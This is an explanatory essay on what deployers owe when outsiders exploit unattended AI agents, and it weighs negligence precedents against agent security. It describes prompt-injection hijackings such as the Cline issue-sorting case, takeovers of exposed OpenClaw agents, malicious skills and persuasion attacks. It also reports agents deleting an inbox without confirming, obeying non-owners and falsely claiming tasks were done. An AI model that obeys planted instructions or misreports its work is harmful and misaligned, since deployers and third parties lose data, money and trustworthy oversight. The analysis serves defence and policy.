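# What deployers owe when outsiders exploit their unattended AI agents

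## Unattended AI agents and the outsiders who exploit them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to act on its answer, an agent sends the email, pays the invoice or changes the code itself. Companies and individuals now leave such agents running unattended, and outsiders have exploited some of them, for example to steal passwords, publish altered software or get goods for free. The outsider is to blame, but it is less clear whether the person who left the agent running should also answer for the harm, and what that person should have to do beforehand to prevent it. Similar legal questions have arisen about airlines whose passengers lack travel documents, landlords whose buildings attract burglars and websites whose users break the law, and the answers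 differ a good deal.

### The parties and the legal terms

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote with a working group from the country's legal community, identifies autonomy, planning and the ability to act through tools as the features that bear on liability. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give more weight to how little human oversight agents have.

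The deployer is the person or organisation that uses an agent for its own purposes and sets the agent's access and permissions. The developer is the company that builds the model or agent software the deployer uses. IMDA further divides developers into suppliers of the model, the tools, the platform and the finished system, and it classes private individuals as "end users", not deployers. For a duty of prevention, it is more useful to distinguish whoever builds the agent from whoever decides what it may access, so a private person who connects an agent to a mailbox is a deployer, just as a bank is. The exploiter is an outsider who uses someone else's agent for purposes its deployer never authorised. The victim is the person harmed, who may be the deployer or someone with no link to the agent.

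To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable even if they were careful. A classic English example is the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, which makes landowners liable for the damage caused when something dangerous they brought onto their land escapes. A civil penalty is a fine that a public authority imposes without a criminal conviction. A safe harbour frees a party from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as promptly removing unlawful material after a complaint.

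### Degrees of being unattended

An agent is unattended when it runs without a person who approves or watches each action as it happens. That covers a wide range.

In the mildest cases, someone reads the agent's log later. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company added another agent as manager for the second phase, and that staff sometimes woke to find the two had been exchanging messages all night about "eternal transcendence". The shop agent could not pay suppliers by itself, because Anthropic withheld the payment screen so that a person would have to approve each purchase. Its purchases were therefore attended,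 while its conversations, pricing and discounts were not, so it makes more sense to ask whether someone is attending to a particular action than to the agent as a whole.

Other agents start work whenever something arrives from outside. The software company Cline had one that ran each time a member of the public posted a problem report, and no employee chose when it ran or saw the text first. Still others run continuously. OpenClaw, a free assistant that appeared in November 2025, does this on the deployer's own computer, where it can manage mail and calendars, run programs and browse the web. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer says that wider access makes these systems more interesting but also more dangerous.

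The most extreme case is an agent that its deployer has forgotten. Nobody has counted these agents, but there are hints that they exist. OpenClaw's developers fixed several serious flaws on 29 January 2026, and the security firm SecurityScorecard later found that 78% of the copies it could see from the internet still ran older versions, according to HEAL Security. Some of those deployers may have forgotten their agents, while others may just have been slow to update them.

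### Hijacking through text the agent reads

Hijacking means making an agent follow an exploiter's instructions, often through text the agent reads while working. A language model receives both its deployer's orders and a stranger's message as text, and can mistake one for the other.

The Cline case is the best documented. Cline is the developer of a coding assistant that programmers install on their own machines. It also became a deployer on 21 December 2025, when it began using a Claude-based agent to sort the problem reports that users post on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) concedes most of what followed. The security researcher Adnan Khan privately warned the company on 1 January 2026 that a report could carry instructions to the agent. Cline did not deal with the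 warning until Khan made it public on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, it shut down the agent's workflow and began replacing the company's credentials, the secret keys that let it publish software. When replacing one of them, staff deleted the wrong key and left the exposed one working.

By then an exploiter already had that key. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a security newsletter, dates the theft to 10:51 p.m. US Eastern time on 27 January and attributes it to someone who had come across Khan's publicly visible test of the weakness. The news site Krebs on Security (2026) relays an account that dates the planted report to 28 January, which is the same night in universal time. Cline could therefore have prevented what came next either by acting on the private warning in the first weeks of January or by cancelling the right key in February.

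At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, the exploiter used the key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and withdrew the altered one at 11:30, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Users and automated systems downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in those eight hours, according to Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026). The number of people affected is probably smaller, since one company's build machines can account for many downloads.

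The altered version differed from the real one only in that it also installed OpenClaw. The severity of this is disputed. The advisory rates it as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, replies that OpenClaw has broad access to a machine and keeps running after the user removes Cline. The advisory is right that no known harm followed, but the exploiter chose the payload and could have shipped something destructive through the same channel. The episode also left an unknown number of people with an agent on their computers that they had never chosen, so it would be odd to call them its deployers.

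### Takeover of exposed agents

An outsider who can reach an agent's controls does not need to trick the agent. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends a protected connection for remote use. Thousands of deployers still put the control page on the open internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 such pages on 31 January 2026, and Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.

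These totals overstate how many agents were open to outsiders, because most of the pages that Censys could reach still required a token, a kind of password. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, found hundreds of exposed servers in a cursory search. According to Krebs on Security, he showed that an intruder on a badly configured server could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages, write to the deployer's contacts in the deployer's name, and filter what the deployer saw. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes how a researcher went from an exposed page to full control of the environment in which the agent ran. A password was not enough protection, because many copies had known flaws. *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor* (Simonovich, 2026) cites a SecurityScorecard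 figure of some 15,200 copies on which attackers could run commands remotely by late February.

Simonovich also reports what looks like a criminal case. On 22 February 2026 a seller on a hackers' forum offered access to the computer of the head of a small British automation company for $25,000 in cryptocurrency. The advertisement emphasised the head's OpenClaw agent, which held private conversations about family and money, the keys to a share-trading account and a route to the company's database. The report relies on the word of the seller, who had joined the forum that month and had no reputation there. The details could also fit an intruder who broke into the computer some other way and found the agent there. Simonovich also says that more than 30,000 agents were "actively compromised". That claim deserves less trust, because it cites Bitsight, Cruz's company, and Cruz's figure counted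 agents visible from the internet.

Some takeovers are outside the deployer's control. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January 2026, left its main database unprotected, and anyone who found one key in the website's code could read and change almost everything in it, according to the security firm Wiz (Fortune, 2026). The breach exposed some 1.5 million account tokens, but the number of real agents behind them is unknown because a Wiz researcher could register a million accounts in minutes. A deployer with an agent on Moltbook could have configured everything on its own side correctly and still lost control of the account.

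### Tampered add-ons

Deployers extend an agent with add-ons, which the OpenClaw community calls skills and shares on a public marketplace, ClawHub. An exploiter can publish a skill that is advertised as useful but also does something harmful. The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub in its first audit, and 824 among more than 10,700 by 16 February 2026. Most belonged to a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives a second security team's higher count of at least 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February, all from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. These skills stole browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only a single file and an account more than a week old.

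Malicious skills seem much rarer across the wider market than the one in thirteen that Koi's later figures imply. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a detector over about 150,000 skills from seven marketplaces and confirmed 400 as malicious, which is fewer than three in a thousand. The true share is at least that high, since the count includes only what one detector caught. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns, which helps to explain the gap. A deployer's risk depends heavily on when it gets its skills and from which marketplace.

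Even a careful deployer might not have noticed the malicious skills. The ClawHavoc accounts imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings, so a deployer who checked for popularity would have been misled. The marketplaces' screening was no guarantee either. Of the malicious skills that *MalSkills* confirmed, 262 were previously unreported and came from three marketplaces that advertise security checks.

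### Persuasion

In Project Vend, Anthropic's employees, as customers, talked an AI shop agent into giving them discount codes and then free goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, without any technical attack. The agent announced that it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

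In the second phase, with newer models and the manager agent in place, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Customers moved on to other requests, and the manager approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused it. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. One employee, with no evidence, persuaded the shop agent that a colleague had been elected chief executive. Anthropic then handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's powers. At the newspaper, the shop gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000 by the count of Gardhouse and colleagues (the newspaper reported "hundreds" in its headline).

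Anthropic had invited these attempts, so strictly speaking nobody exploited the agent against its deployer's wishes. The trials show how persuasion works when people deliberately try it. They also used models from 2025, which stronger ones have since replaced.

Failures in practice usually involve more than one kind of problem. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) reviewed more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security reports about OpenClaw and kept 342 that described a concrete concern. These are complaints and warnings, not confirmed break-ins. They contained 521 instances of recognised software weaknesses, most often poor access control, leaked secrets, planted instructions and unsafe execution of commands. A single Reddit post described four problems, all in the deployer's settings or habits: an exposed control page, a disabled sandbox,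 passwords in plain text and too little logging.

### Where exploitation stops

Exploitation here means misuse by an outsider. A clerk who tells the company's payment agent to send money to the clerk's own account is an insider, whom the deployer hired, trained and could have supervised, and the law already has rules about employers and their staff.

Exploitation in this sense also requires that the agent belong to someone other than the attacker. Amazon's cloud division disclosed, and Krebs on Security reported, that in early 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. The attacker was the deployer, so a duty on deployers would have fallen on the criminal, who would have ignored it. Any prevention would have had to come from the AI services and the owners of the devices.

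Some agents do harm without any outsider involved. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The shop agent once insisted that it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. Exploitation is hard for the law because a third person's wrongdoing comes between the deployer and the harm, and these cases lack that complication. In practice, though, the two can look alike. An agent that empties a mailbox may have misread its instructions or obeyed a line in somebody's email, and the only way to tell which is to check a record of what it had read.

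A harder case to classify is one where a shop lets its service agent grant refunds within 30 days of a sale, and a customer persuades it to grant one on day 60. The agent makes the same mistake whatever the customer says, but whether the customer has exploited it depends on whether they were honest. A customer who truthfully explains that the parcel came late and asks for an exception has done nothing wrong. The bare definition would still count this as exploitation, because the customer is an outsider and the shop didn't authorise the refund, but the agent has simply exceeded its authority, as a new shop assistant might. A customer who invents a breakage is exploiting the agent, though with a lie that also works on human assistants. A customer who types a message disguised as an order from head office is exploiting it too, by hijacking it.

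The shop's own conduct can make even this unclear. If the shop gave the agent no clear limits, there may be no use of it that counts as unauthorised. A customer who obtained store credit from Project Vend's manager agent, which approved most of the requests it received, could fairly say that management had agreed to it.

### Whose loss it is

Only the shop loses money on the refund. It does not need a legal duty to make it protect its own money, because if the losses mount, it will narrow the agent's permissions or go back to human staff. The same is true of Project Vend, where Anthropic and its partner paid for every free console and cube. But if the shop is an online marketplace and the refund comes out of an independent seller's balance, the agent's deployer has given away someone else's money.

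Suppose a precaution costs $100 a year and prevents, on average, $50 of loss to the deployer and $500 to strangers. The precaution is well worth taking overall, but a deployer that counts only its own losses will not take it. Contracts can partly correct this by dividing losses in advance between a deployer and its customers or suppliers. But people outside a contract generally cannot enforce it, as IMDA points out, and the victims of an exploited agent will often be among them.

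Many cases involve both kinds of loss. ClawHavoc stole mostly from the deployers who installed its skills, but a stolen work password can also give access to an employer's systems. If the seller told the truth, the head of the British company lost private conversations and trading keys, and the company's customers lost control of their details in its database. The friends and colleagues whose messages are in an exposed agent's history never agreed to have them stored there.

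People can also be careless when their own money and secrets are at risk. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, thinks that many people install OpenClaw on a personal laptop without any isolation, and Shea-Blymyer doubts that most average users can fully understand the risks. Their carelessness is a reason for the developer to provide warnings and safer settings. It is a weaker reason to make users liable, since the threat of liability does little to make people careful if they do not see the danger.

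Cline understood AI agents better than most deployers, and its own reputation was at stake, yet it did not address Khan's warning for 39 days. The programmers who would install the altered release did not help run the issue-sorting agent and could not decide what it had access to.

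## What a deployer can foresee and prevent

It is fair to demand precautions from a deployer only if the deployer could have foreseen the harm and made it rarer or less severe. Courts apply their own tests of foreseeability to facts about what experts had told deployers, how often attacks occur and succeed, and how well the available precautions work.

### Warnings and attacks so far

Security specialists call hijacking through text "prompt injection". Developers were testing for it by early 2025, when Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* described the automated attacks the company used to find weaknesses in its own models. That August, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) published a warning titled *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*. A reader replied by listing five layers of defence that Google had described in June,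 one of which asks the user to confirm an action.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed with a warning on 8 December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Cline switched on its issue-sorting agent 13 days later. Cline, a software company, therefore had public notice of this kind of attack before it let strangers' text reach an agent, and it also received a private warning in January. Someone who installed OpenClaw at home that winter has a better excuse, since these warnings appeared mostly on security blogs and in the trade press.

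It is harder to establish how often agents meet hostile text. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. It then had its Gemini model judge the intention behind each match and checked the results by hand. Many early matches were harmless because they came from articles quoting examples of prompt injection. The real attempts included pranks, promotion of one business over its rivals, and traps set by site owners to waste the time of unwanted agents. A small number were meant to steal data, and some sites carried commands to delete the files on the user's machine.

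The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying count, so the increase could be from a few dozen pages or from many thousands, and the percentage doesn't show how likely a given agent is to encounter a malicious page. Most attempts were crude and looked like individuals experimenting. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and suspects organised tooling, but neither company found a sophisticated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

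The archive also leaves out most social media, anything behind a login and all private email, so the figures are of little use to someone whose agent reads a mailbox. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers now use agents to cut their costs. By 2026 a business that let an agent read strangers' text could foresee that some of it would be hostile, but not how much or when.

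### How often hijacking succeeds

The most detailed figures come from the safety report that Anthropic published with its model Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against the model. The safeguards are probes that inspect incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic added a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

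| Test | Design | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 2.64% | 0% |

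The rates depend heavily on the attacker. In both coding tests, the attacker was an automated system that the security company Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios it would face. The stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The browser attacks had worked on an older model, and nobody adapted them to the new one. The zero in the last row therefore means that the safeguards stopped a fixed set of attacks, which is a weaker result than stopping an attacker who adapts.

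Anthropic regards the coding tests as harsher than real life, because real attackers seldom know the target's set-up and they risk detection if they keep trying. The first point is reasonable, but the second is much weaker for an unattended agent, since repeated attempts expose an attacker only if a person or an alarm system is monitoring for them.

The stronger coding test also showed that a deployer can choose the most resistant model available and still get answers from one that is easier to hijack. A deployer could hardly have guessed this. When a request to Fable 5.1 trips a filter against misuse for hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. That happened to about 64% of the requests in this test. Every successful attack came through the older model, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

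Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that allows comparison between developers. It was built with British and American government institutes from 1,804 attacks devised in public contests, across 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Anthropic published this comparison and had an interest in the result. But it left out models that the contests had targeted, saying that the attacks were tailored to them, and its own models ran without the probes.

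According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 show that the model's three versions scored almost perfectly against known attacks that came through connected services, but between 0.897 and 0.946 against attacks that came through searches and tool calls. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about 5% to 10% of the attacks in the second group got through. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) draws a similar contrast between attacks typed into a chat and attacks that arrive in outside content, the kind an unattended agent mostly faces.

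These numbers go out of date fast. In a similar but not identical test in May 2026, reported by VentureBeat, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of browser attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The later Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every hijacking test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1.

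More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. In the older coding test, attackers succeeded about nine times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, a model from a less powerful line. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the low-cost Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers, though it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when operating a computer through its screen. To know how resistant a model is, a deployer would have to read the test results for its own kind of task, and few small businesses will do that.

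### How small chances add up

An agent that runs all year may face many attempts, so even a 0.1% success rate can add up to a substantial risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an agent receives one hostile message a day, at Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one hijacking in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. At the 0.4% that Gray Swan measured for Opus 5, it is about 77%. The published rates are rounded, so the 31% figure could be off by ten points or so in either direction.

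Attempts are not independent, and the measured rates climb more slowly than the formula predicts. For 15 attempts, the formula predicts 1.5% for Fable 5.1 and 5.8% for Opus 5, but Gray Swan measured 1.0% and 4.8%. The gap was much wider for an older model, Opus 4.6, in a test reported by VentureBeat, where 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of a break-in would have passed 79% by the eighth try, but it had reached only 78.6% by the 200th. A likely reason is that some scenarios are hard, so an attacker who has failed at one many times will probably fail again. However, a year of real exposure also brings new attackers with new methods. The 31% is best treated as a rough guide to how quickly the risk grows.

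The same arithmetic applies across deployers. An exploiter can send one email to a thousand inboxes at no extra cost, and if 0.1% of attempts succeed, the email will hijack one agent on average. But agents built on the same model tend to fail in the same way, so most such emails would probably hijack no agents, and an occasional one would hijack many at once.

The programmer Simon Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker needs only one success. He is right about a determined attacker with a particular target, but not about scattered attacks. In the stronger coding test, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, yet the determined attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 before. For scattered attacks, if a further safeguard stops nine in ten of those that would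 have succeeded against the agent in the example above, the agent's yearly risk falls from 31% to under 4%.

A deployer's expected loss is roughly the number of hostile texts the agent reads, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage a successful one does. The developer has the most influence over the chance of success, while the deployer decides what the agent reads and what it can damage.

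### Whether anyone can remove the weakness

The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says that language models' weakness to hijacking "may never be totally mitigated". It compares hijacking with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to a database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.

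According to The Record, the NCSC therefore calls hijacking a "residual risk" and says people should manage it through how they design, build and operate a system. That might mean not using agents for some purposes. The NCSC also mentions one proposed remedy that its inventor admitted would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Developers have not disputed this point. Gavish (2026), writing on behalf of Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes the closest thing to a rebuttal, a design called CaMeL. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from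 and enforces fixed rules about its use, so text from a stranger cannot silently change the commands, however persuasive a model might find it. This answers the NCSC only in part, because the security comes from the system around the model, and the model remains as easy to fool as before. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also accepts that fixed rules alone may not leave an agent useful enough.

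### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The simplest precaution is to give an agent less access. An agent that sorts problem reports only needs to read and label them. If it cannot run commands, a planted instruction to run one will fail even if the model tries to follow it. A hijacker can still misuse the access that remains. For example, an agent with authority to refund $50 can refund $50 to a hundred people unless the deployer also limits the daily total. The main drawback of restricting access is inconvenience, especially for recurring jobs, which are the ones people most want an unattended agent to do. Some tools let a deployer grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that this works poorly for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

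An attacker can generally steal data through an agent only if the agent can access private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta" and propose that no agent should have all three at once. A mail assistant has all three by default. Its deployer can remove one by letting it read only mail from known senders, showing it only part of the inbox, or letting it write only to approved addresses. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, and a sales agent can't do its job without reading messages from strangers.

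The rule also covers only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' text and can pay invoices or delete files may do serious damage without leaking anything, so deployers also need to keep payments and deletions apart from strangers' text. Splitting the work between two agents helps only if the second does not simply read whatever the first writes, since planted instructions can pass from one agent to another.

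A deployer can also run the agent in an isolated environment, meaning a separate machine or a walled-off part of one that holds no personal files or saved passwords. The malicious skills on ClawHub would have had little to steal there. Isolation doesn't protect accounts that the deployer then connects to the agent, such as a mailbox. It also requires a spare or rented machine and some technical skill, which a company can supply fairly easily but many private users probably can't.

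Deployers can also buy filters. *Beyond guardrails*, by the software company Red Hat, argues that a small filtering model misses attacks that the larger model behind it will interpret and follow, while a filter as powerful as the main model slows every request and raises costs. Red Hat treats filters as a safety net for known attacks, and the figures above support that view.

### Approval, logs and upkeep

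Human approval can stop a hijacking at the last moment if the person understands what they are approving. It is most valuable for irreversible actions, such as sending money, deleting records or publishing software. But it also makes it less useful to leave the agent unattended. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes half a minute, someone spends an hour and forty minutes a day answering. People who face that many requests start to approve them without checking, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that approval can then become an illusion of oversight. When several agents work in parallel, checking each output is impractical. Requiring approval only for payments takes less time, but in Project Vend it did not stop the agent from giving away the stock.

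Logs don't stop attacks by themselves, but they let a deployer notice an attack under way, find out what the agent had read, and tell victims what happened. They need to come from the software around the agent, because the agent's own account may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted, sometimes as attackers, with agents that had email accounts, chat access, file storage and the ability to run commands. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Storage is cheap, but a person or program has to read the logs, and a full record of an email agent's work is also a second copy of everyone's correspondence.

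Prompt updates close known flaws. Many copies of OpenClaw still ran old versions after the January fixes, which left them exposed to attacks that their deployers could have prevented with a free update. But automatic updating has its own risk. The altered version of Cline was available for only eight hours, and it reached some victims because their systems installed the newest release as soon as it appeared. Those victims could have avoided it by waiting a day before installing routine updates, while still applying security fixes at once. That policy requires deployers to tell security fixes from routine updates, but an exploiter can label a malicious release as a security fix.

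Shutting down an agent that nobody uses is the least burdensome precaution, since the deployer gives up nothing of value. The deployer does need to keep a list of its agents so that someone notices when one is no longer used. It also has to disable the agent's passwords and keys, which may still work after the program is switched off. Cline left a key working because its staff deleted the wrong one. If the deployer plans to restart the agent later, it may also need to clear the agent's memory, because a planted instruction can remain there and take effect long after the original message is gone.

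### What only the developer or only the deployer can fix

The Frontier Model Forum calls the security of agents a shared responsibility. The technical division it describes is sound, though its members build the models and so have a reason to favour sharing responsibility. The people it calls "users" are also deployers, because they decide what an agent may access.

Only the developer can train a model to resist planted instructions, decide which model answers when a filter triggers, or repair a flaw in the agent software. A deployer can ask for these things or change supplier. But the developer of a general-purpose agent cannot set the right limits for a business it has never seen. Those limits depend on facts only the deployer knows, for example that the mailbox contains medical records, that the refund limit is ten times what the job requires, or that the employee who set up the agent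 left in March.

Several precautions depend on both the developer and the deployer. The developer has to build the approval screen, the log and the isolated environment before a deployer can switch them on, and outsiders such as Moltbook can undo the work of either. Default settings matter a great deal because many deployers never change them. Anthropic has made the probes and action filter the default in its coding tool, Claude Code. A default stops protecting people once someone changes it, as happened with the thousands of OpenClaw control pages on the open internet.

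## When the law makes people answer for a stranger's wrongdoing

A deployer who could have foreseen an attack and easily prevented it may still owe the victim nothing. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, where most negligence law comes from judges' decisions in individual cases, people generally have no duty to protect others from a third party's deliberate wrongdoing. Someone who watches a thief break into a neighbour's car does not have to call the police. To win compensation in negligence, the victim of an exploited agent has to show either that the deployer did more than stand by or that an exception applies.

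### The general rule and its exceptions

The UK Supreme Court recently addressed the rule in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). In 2014 a driver named Martin Kendall skidded on black ice and reported it. Police officers put out a warning sign and swept up the debris, then left and took the sign with them. About 20 minutes later another driver lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, and both men died. The judges called the officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to the public, but held that they owed Tindall no duty in negligence. The officers had not created the ice, and they had no reason to know that Kendall would have kept warning other drivers if they had not come.

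The judges distinguished making matters worse, which usually creates a duty of care, from failing to help, which usually does not. A court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. A driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake counts as making matters worse, even though the mistake seems to be only a failure to act, because the car could not have rolled into anyone if the driver had never taken it out.

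People who have not made matters worse may still have a duty if they control the wrongdoer. In 1962 three officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour for a training exercise and went to bed instead of watching them. Seven escaped, took a yacht and collided with another, which they then boarded and damaged further. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords held that the officers owed the second yacht's owner a duty of care.

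A relationship with the victim can also create a duty. In one case discussed in *Tindall*, an ambulance service repeatedly assured a woman having an asthma attack that help would arrive within minutes, and the court held that the service owed her a duty. In another, a woman told an emergency call handler that her former partner was coming back to kill her, and he did. The police owed her no duty because the handler had promised only to pass on the call. Landlords and shops sometimes owe tenants and customers protection for similar reasons.

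The exception most relevant to agents covers people who create a danger that others are likely to set off. In Lord Goff's example from the House of Lords' *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd; Maloco v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987), a man stores the fireworks for a village display in an unlocked shed, as everyone in the village knows, and boys get in and start a fire that burns down the house next door. The man might well be liable. DLA Piper's *Court of Appeal agrees it is arguable that a duty of care* (2021) describes a claim of this kind against the shipping company Maran over a man who died while dismantling a ship in Bangladesh. The Court of Appeal held only that the claim was arguable, so it settled little about how far the exception extends. In *Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police v Esengul Woodcock* (2025), about a stabbing the police had failed to prevent, the Court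 of Appeal again included among the exceptions creating a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

American courts start from the same rule. The Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of case law, which judges often follow, say that people have no duty to control a third party's conduct unless they have a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim. But they also treat it as negligent to give someone an opportunity for crime when the risk is foreseeable and unreasonable. Under the third Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of care, and most disputes are about whether they were careful enough.

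### When a criminal's act breaks the chain

A careless defendant is not liable if a later event breaks the chain of causation, meaning that it counts as the real cause of the harm. In *Dorset Yacht*, Lord Reid held that a third party's action breaks the chain unless it was "something very likely to happen". If it was very likely, it does not matter whether it was innocent or criminal. He did not think it was enough for the action to be foreseeable. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, but nobody would call a win the probable result. The escape was different because five of the seven had escaped from custody before and there were boats moored around the island.

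Lord Reid relied on a Scottish case from 1889. A promoter had advertised that a balloon would come down at a recreation ground surrounded by farmland. It landed in a neighbouring field, and a crowd that came to see it broke down the fences and trampled the crops. The court let the farmers' claim against the promoter go ahead because he should have expected the crowd to do that.

The crime in *Smith v Littlewoods* was less predictable. Littlewoods had bought an empty cinema in Dunfermline to replace it with a supermarket. Five weeks later, intruders started a fire there that seriously damaged a café and left a church fit only for demolition. Local people had seen youngsters on the premises before, but nobody had told Littlewoods or the police, so Lord Brandon concluded that the fire was not reasonably foreseeable. Lord Griffiths emphasised the burden of prevention, because only a 24-hour guard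 was likely to have stopped the fire and the country had tens of thousands of similar empty buildings.

Lord Griffiths also distrusted, with good reason, the way the claimants' lawyer had added one foreseeable possibility to another until a fire seemed probable. If a break-in, a fire and its spread to the neighbours each have a 50% chance once the previous step has happened, all three will happen only one time in eight. In the same appeals, also known as *Maloco v Littlewoods*, Lord Mackay held that the more unpredictable a person's behaviour, the more probable the resulting loss must be before a court will call it reasonably foreseeable.

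### Vehicles left with the key inside

The closest precedents for an exploited agent concern vehicles that thieves stole and crashed. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver had left a truck in a public alley in Washington with the key in the ignition. An unknown person drove it away and injured the plaintiff, and the D.C. Circuit held the truck's owner liable. The decision rested on a traffic ordinance against leaving vehicles unlocked. The court reasoned, in a passage later quoted in *Bullock v. Dahlstrom*, that breaking the ordinance was negligence because it was a safety measure, and that its purpose was to prevent this kind of accident.

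The decision had critics on the same court, including Judge Clark, who dissented when the majority applied it again in *R. W. Claxton, Inc. v. Schaff* in 1948. It also had limits. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company*, a thief took a truck from a business lot in Washington and apparently crashed it many hours later, 15 miles south of Petersburg, Virginia. The judges held that the owner's carelessness was too remote from the crash in time, place and circumstances.

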